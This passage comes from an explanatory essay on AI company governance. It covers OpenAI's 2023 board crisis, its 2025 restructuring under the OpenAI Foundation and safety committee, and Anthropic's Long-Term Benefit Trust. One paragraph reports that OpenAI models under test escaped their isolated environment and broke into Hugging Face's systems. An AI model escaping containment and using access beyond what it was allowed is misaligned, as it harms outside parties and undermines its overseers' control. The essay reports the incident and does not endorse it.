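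Sutskever's reversal is better evidence for the structural account. He changed sides because he thought the company would not survive, not because he lacked an explanation for the firing. He had written the case against Altman and still stood by its main charge years later. Murati had also heard the directors' reasons, but she wanted Altman to stay.

Staff and investors can abandon most companies, and boards still replace chief executives, so OpenAI's structure alone does not show that any board would have lost. The directors made staff and investors more likely to leave together by surprising everyone, withholding their evidence, and discussing Altman's return the day after they fired him. Altman asked Murati why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if it was convinced he had to go. The structure made the decision easy to reverse, and the directors' handling of it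 gave people more reason to try. A better-prepared board would have had a better chance of making the decision last, though it is impossible to say how much better.

Altman has also called the outcome a failure. In a 2024 podcast interview that Musk's lawyer played at the trial, he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that in practice it had not quite worked, which was "its own kind of governance failure". When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him there, he added that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. This describes the formal steps accurately but leaves out the pressure under which the directors took them.

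### Is this peculiar to nonprofits?

Ordinary companies have seen similar reversals. In June 2014, the board of Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. Employees protested and disrupted deliveries, customers shopped elsewhere, and by the end of August Demoulas was back after agreeing to buy out the relatives who controlled the company. No outside company had offered to hire all the workers, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff, so a staff revolt can succeed without such an offer. OpenAI's dispute could not end in a buyout because its nonprofit had no shares to sell, so its directors had to agree to leave.

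The chipmaker Nvidia is a looser comparison. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive in November 2026 after reports about personal conduct, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Scripps News' *Jensen Huang was reinstated at Nvidia. What happened to other ousted CEOs?* (2026) compared the episode with earlier boardroom upheavals. Because Huang had resigned, the board did not have to reverse a dismissal. The case shows that a company answerable to shareholders can also take back a prominent leader quickly, but it does not show whether a hostile board could have kept one out.

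### Can staff restrain management too?

*Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, described the staff's action as "informal unionization without the actual union". Employees used that power to restore their chief executive in 2023 and used it again in 2026, against OpenAI's president.

Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise unlimited sums) that campaigned against candidates who favoured stricter AI regulation, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). They gave half of it. In *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, an employee told Transformer that staff had confronted OpenAI's head of global affairs about the fund at a tense meeting in May. OpenAI publicly distanced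 itself from the group on 1 June. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that, by the start of October, Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million.

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal messages, attributes the president's retreat to staff pressure. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) attributes it to fear that employees would leave for Anthropic. If that is right, the threat of departures that defeated the board in 2023 can also restrain the company's leaders.

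That demand was much smaller than asking OpenAI to delay a model or forgo revenue, since it only required Brockman to give up a personal donation. Employees have no legal duty to the mission, and many own shares whose value depends on the company's growth. They may resist management when they dislike its politics but side with it against a safety decision that would cost them money. A board cannot count on their help unless it can persuade them, which the 2023 directors failed to do.

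## What did the episode change in the case for benefit corporations and trusts?

In May 2024, six months after leaving OpenAI's board, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that the public cannot rely on AI companies to govern themselves. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI, and that OpenAI had failed. They concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner) and that governments therefore had to regulate the industry.

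Toner and McCauley's argument applies to more than OpenAI's old structure. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. At each company, a separate body with a duty to the mission chose most or all of the directors. If Toner and McCauley are right, the public should not rely on either company's structure.

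### From one company to all of them

OpenAI's legal structure was very favourable to mission-driven governance, because investors had no vote and the directors' duty was to the mission. But conditions were less favourable in practice, because one backer supplied the company's computing, employees were about to sell shares, and the directors relied on the chief executive for most of what they knew about the company. A company with several computing suppliers and a board with its own staff might be easier to govern, even if its investors could vote.

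It is also uncertain how much profit contributed to the failure, because employees of a charity with no investors might walk out too if its directors did not explain a dismissal.

The word "reliably" makes Toner and McCauley's claim easier to defend, because they needed to show only that a mission-driven board can hold all the formal power and still lose. One case is enough to show that, but not to show how often such boards would fail or whether a better design would fail less often.

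The failure of self-governance also does not prove that governments would do better. Toner and McCauley acknowledged this, warning that badly designed rules could burden smaller companies and that leading AI companies might capture their regulators, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024). Taylor and Summers disputed their account of events at OpenAI but agreed that AI needs effective regulation, as Kachwala reported in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*. That agreement is limited, since "effective regulation" could mean almost anything from a reporting rule to a licence.

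Toner later made more specific proposals in a TED talk covered in OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*, calling for audits and for incident reports like those that follow plane crashes. Both would work the same way for a charity, a PBC or an ordinary company. An article in Lawfare proposes keeping a board or trust at the top and adding internal safety teams that report directly to it, outside the chief executive's control. Such teams might have helped the 2023 directors check what Altman told them.

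### What Delaware law asks of a benefit corporation

A Delaware PBC names a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the named benefit. They may put the benefit first in a particular decision, but the law does not require them to. Courts will generally accept the balance that informed and disinterested directors strike, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

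Stockholders elect the directors, as in any other company, unless the certificate gives that right to someone else. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing duty. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a 2% stake would have been worth about $10 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Listing therefore makes a lawsuit much easier to bring, but stockholders have little reason to object when the company favors profit.

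A public benefit corporation (PBC) does not have to report to the public on its progress, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The statement's signatories, three lawyers and policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee, had campaigned against the restructuring. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic with that of Google DeepMind, which also promises to benefit humanity although its parent company is not a PBC. The missions are similar, which suggests that a stated purpose does little by itself and that the important differences are in who chooses the directors and who can enforce their duties.

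### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would run its own affairs, while the nonprofit would fund work in health care, education and science. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 instead left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

The Foundation received 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation would therefore lose an ordinary shareholder vote if the others united against it. Its control comes from special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and the right to remove them.

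Under the old structure, the nonprofit controlled the whole business but reportedly held only about 2% of the equity, plus a claim on all profits above the investors' caps. The restructuring gave it a much larger stake but narrower control.

Other stockholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On October 2025 figures, the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, so removing a director against its wishes would take about nine in ten of the remaining shares, which is impossible without Microsoft's. Even if the vote succeeded, only the Foundation could appoint the replacements.

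The agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI contains the main safety terms:

- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or anything else.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, has a right of approval over the PBC's actions in this area. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
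- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings.

On everything else, the directors again balance the mission against other interests, including those of shareholders. Not For Private Gain regretted that the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, for instance. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's right of approval, so outsiders cannot tell which matters fall outside "safety and security".

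The California agreement also leaves the Foundation's board free to give up the Class N shares, and with them its control, although it must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control. The Foundation has acquired a financial interest too, a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed and could bias the committee's decisions on releases.

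### Fundraising, regulators and the crisis

The main reason OpenAI gave for restructuring, in 2024, was that it needed a more conventional company to raise the capital its work required, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The new structure removed the caps on investors' returns. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* notes that part of SoftBank's $40 billion investment in April 2025 depended on this change or a similar one.

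The attorneys general of Delaware and California were largely responsible for the nonprofit keeping control of OpenAI. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, the Delaware Department of Justice (2025) credits OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. OpenAI describes their influence more mildly, but its accounts are compatible with Delaware's. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its board had decided after deliberating, consulting civic leaders and engaging with both offices. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) said that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of the discussions.

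Another motive may have been to prevent a takeover. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a bid from Musk. Such rights can protect the current leadership from investors as well as the mission.

The crisis had more direct effects inside OpenAI. When the company published the summary of the WilmerHale review in March 2024, it also announced new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and a board committee on mission and strategy. The Safety and Security Committee is harder to attribute to the crisis, because OpenAI announced it two days after Toner and McCauley's article appeared but tied it to the training of its next model.

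The firing may still have influenced the restructuring by making investors wary of a board they could not vote out, but fundraising and the attorneys general's involvement are enough to explain the terms of the deal.

### The same people on both boards

The Foundation can exercise independent control over the PBC only if its directors are independent. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC board they were supposed to oversee. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. Critics reply that directors cannot easily supervise decisions they have just made as members of the PBC's board. *Not For Private Gain* argued that the Foundation's power to dismiss PBC directors means almost nothing if the people who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the PBC.

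The agreements required that, within a year, a second director sit only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to that board and to the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Critics of the company calculate in *OpenAI Report Card* that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still also sit on the company's board. They accept that Christiano's appointment met the requirement but call it the bare minimum.

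Just before that appointment, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It rated five as met and eight as presumably met, usually because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially breached: the mission-only rule on safety, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

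The best evidence that the safety committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. In the quoted testimony, he does not say which models these were or how long the delays lasted, and his account does not show what would happen if the committee blocked a release that OpenAI badly wanted.

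The review's main concern was whether the Foundation had the capacity to oversee the PBC. The committee consisted of part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them. The Foundation also lacked a chief executive. At the trial, Taylor described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The remark fits the group's concern, though he was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to describe the Foundation's oversight role.

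In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. Not For Private Gain treats the incident as a reason to doubt that the mission-only rule governs daily decisions. The incident does not prove that the rule was broken, because people who consider only safety can still misjudge a risk. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but the public does not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes.

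### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic announced a different design, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board fired Altman. The trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors, and may not directly hold Anthropic stock. They elect a majority of the company's board through a single special share.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an October post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the company's board was chosen before its planned share sale. The trust chose four of the seven directors, though one of those seats was vacant. Common shareholders chose two (Dario and Daniela Amodei), and holders of preferred shares chose one. The certificate of incorporation gave shareholders no way to override the trust, so loops inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Anthropic had said in 2023 that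 sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for the share sale on 26 October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trust would keep its board majority, while a holding company owned by the seven co-founders would hold one share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders would lose that vote if fewer than three of them remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so how well it protects the mission depends on who can amend it, and in particular on whether the founders' votes count.

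Anthropic's trust is more clearly separated from management than OpenAI's Foundation is, since the trustees do not also run the company. But it has no equivalent of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, who can act against the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes the company's progress and closes with commentary from the trust, and the company promises a new report each year.

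### One dispute, four structures

Suppose the events of November 2023 happened again in each kind of company. Several directors conclude that the chief executive has misled them and vote to dismiss him. Most of the staff threaten to leave, and the largest investor offers to hire them.

| Structure | Who could dismiss the chief executive? | Who could replace the directors? | What could staff and investors still do? |
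|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2023 | A majority of the nonprofit's board | The directors themselves, by majority | Staff could leave and investors could hire them, but neither had a vote |
| OpenAI in late 2026 | A majority of the PBC's board | The Foundation's board; two-thirds of stockholders could remove some directors but not choose new ones | The same as in 2023, and stockholders could campaign to remove directors |
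| Anthropic after its planned share sale | A majority of its board | The trustees, for most seats | Staff could leave and investors could hire them; public shareholders would have little say |
| An ordinary PBC | A majority of its board | Stockholders | Staff could leave, and investors with enough votes could replace the board |

At today's OpenAI, if the PBC's board refused to act, the Foundation's board could replace it. Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes for a majority of the Foundation's 11 directors, all from people who also sit on the PBC's board. The same people would therefore decide the matter on either board, but under different duties. As PBC directors, they would have to weigh shareholders' losses against a complaint about the chief executive's candour, unless the complaint concerned safety. Murati's allegation that Altman misled her about a safety review would probably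 count as a safety issue, but his silence about the Startup Fund probably would not. As Foundation directors, they would owe their duty to the mission in both cases, which was the only duty the 2023 directors had.

Anthropic's trustees could not dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they could elect directors willing to do it. They would need to fill the vacant seat that loops described first, because a vote of six directors could split three to three, and the chief executive breaks ties. Unless conflict-of-interest rules stopped him, Dario Amodei could have cast the deciding vote on his own dismissal. If the directors then sought a merger, as OpenAI's did, the founders could probably block it with their 50.1%, because Delaware law normally requires a stockholder vote on a merger.

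An ordinary public benefit corporation would protect the directors least. Investors who wanted the chief executive back could elect a new board without having to hire anyone. A founder with most of the votes could reverse his own dismissal.

The special shares at OpenAI and Anthropic guard against that kind of defeat, but not against pressure from staff and a supplier, which is what overcame OpenAI's board in 2023. Like OpenAI, Anthropic depends on employees who would be hard to replace and on investors, Amazon and Google, that supply its computing power.
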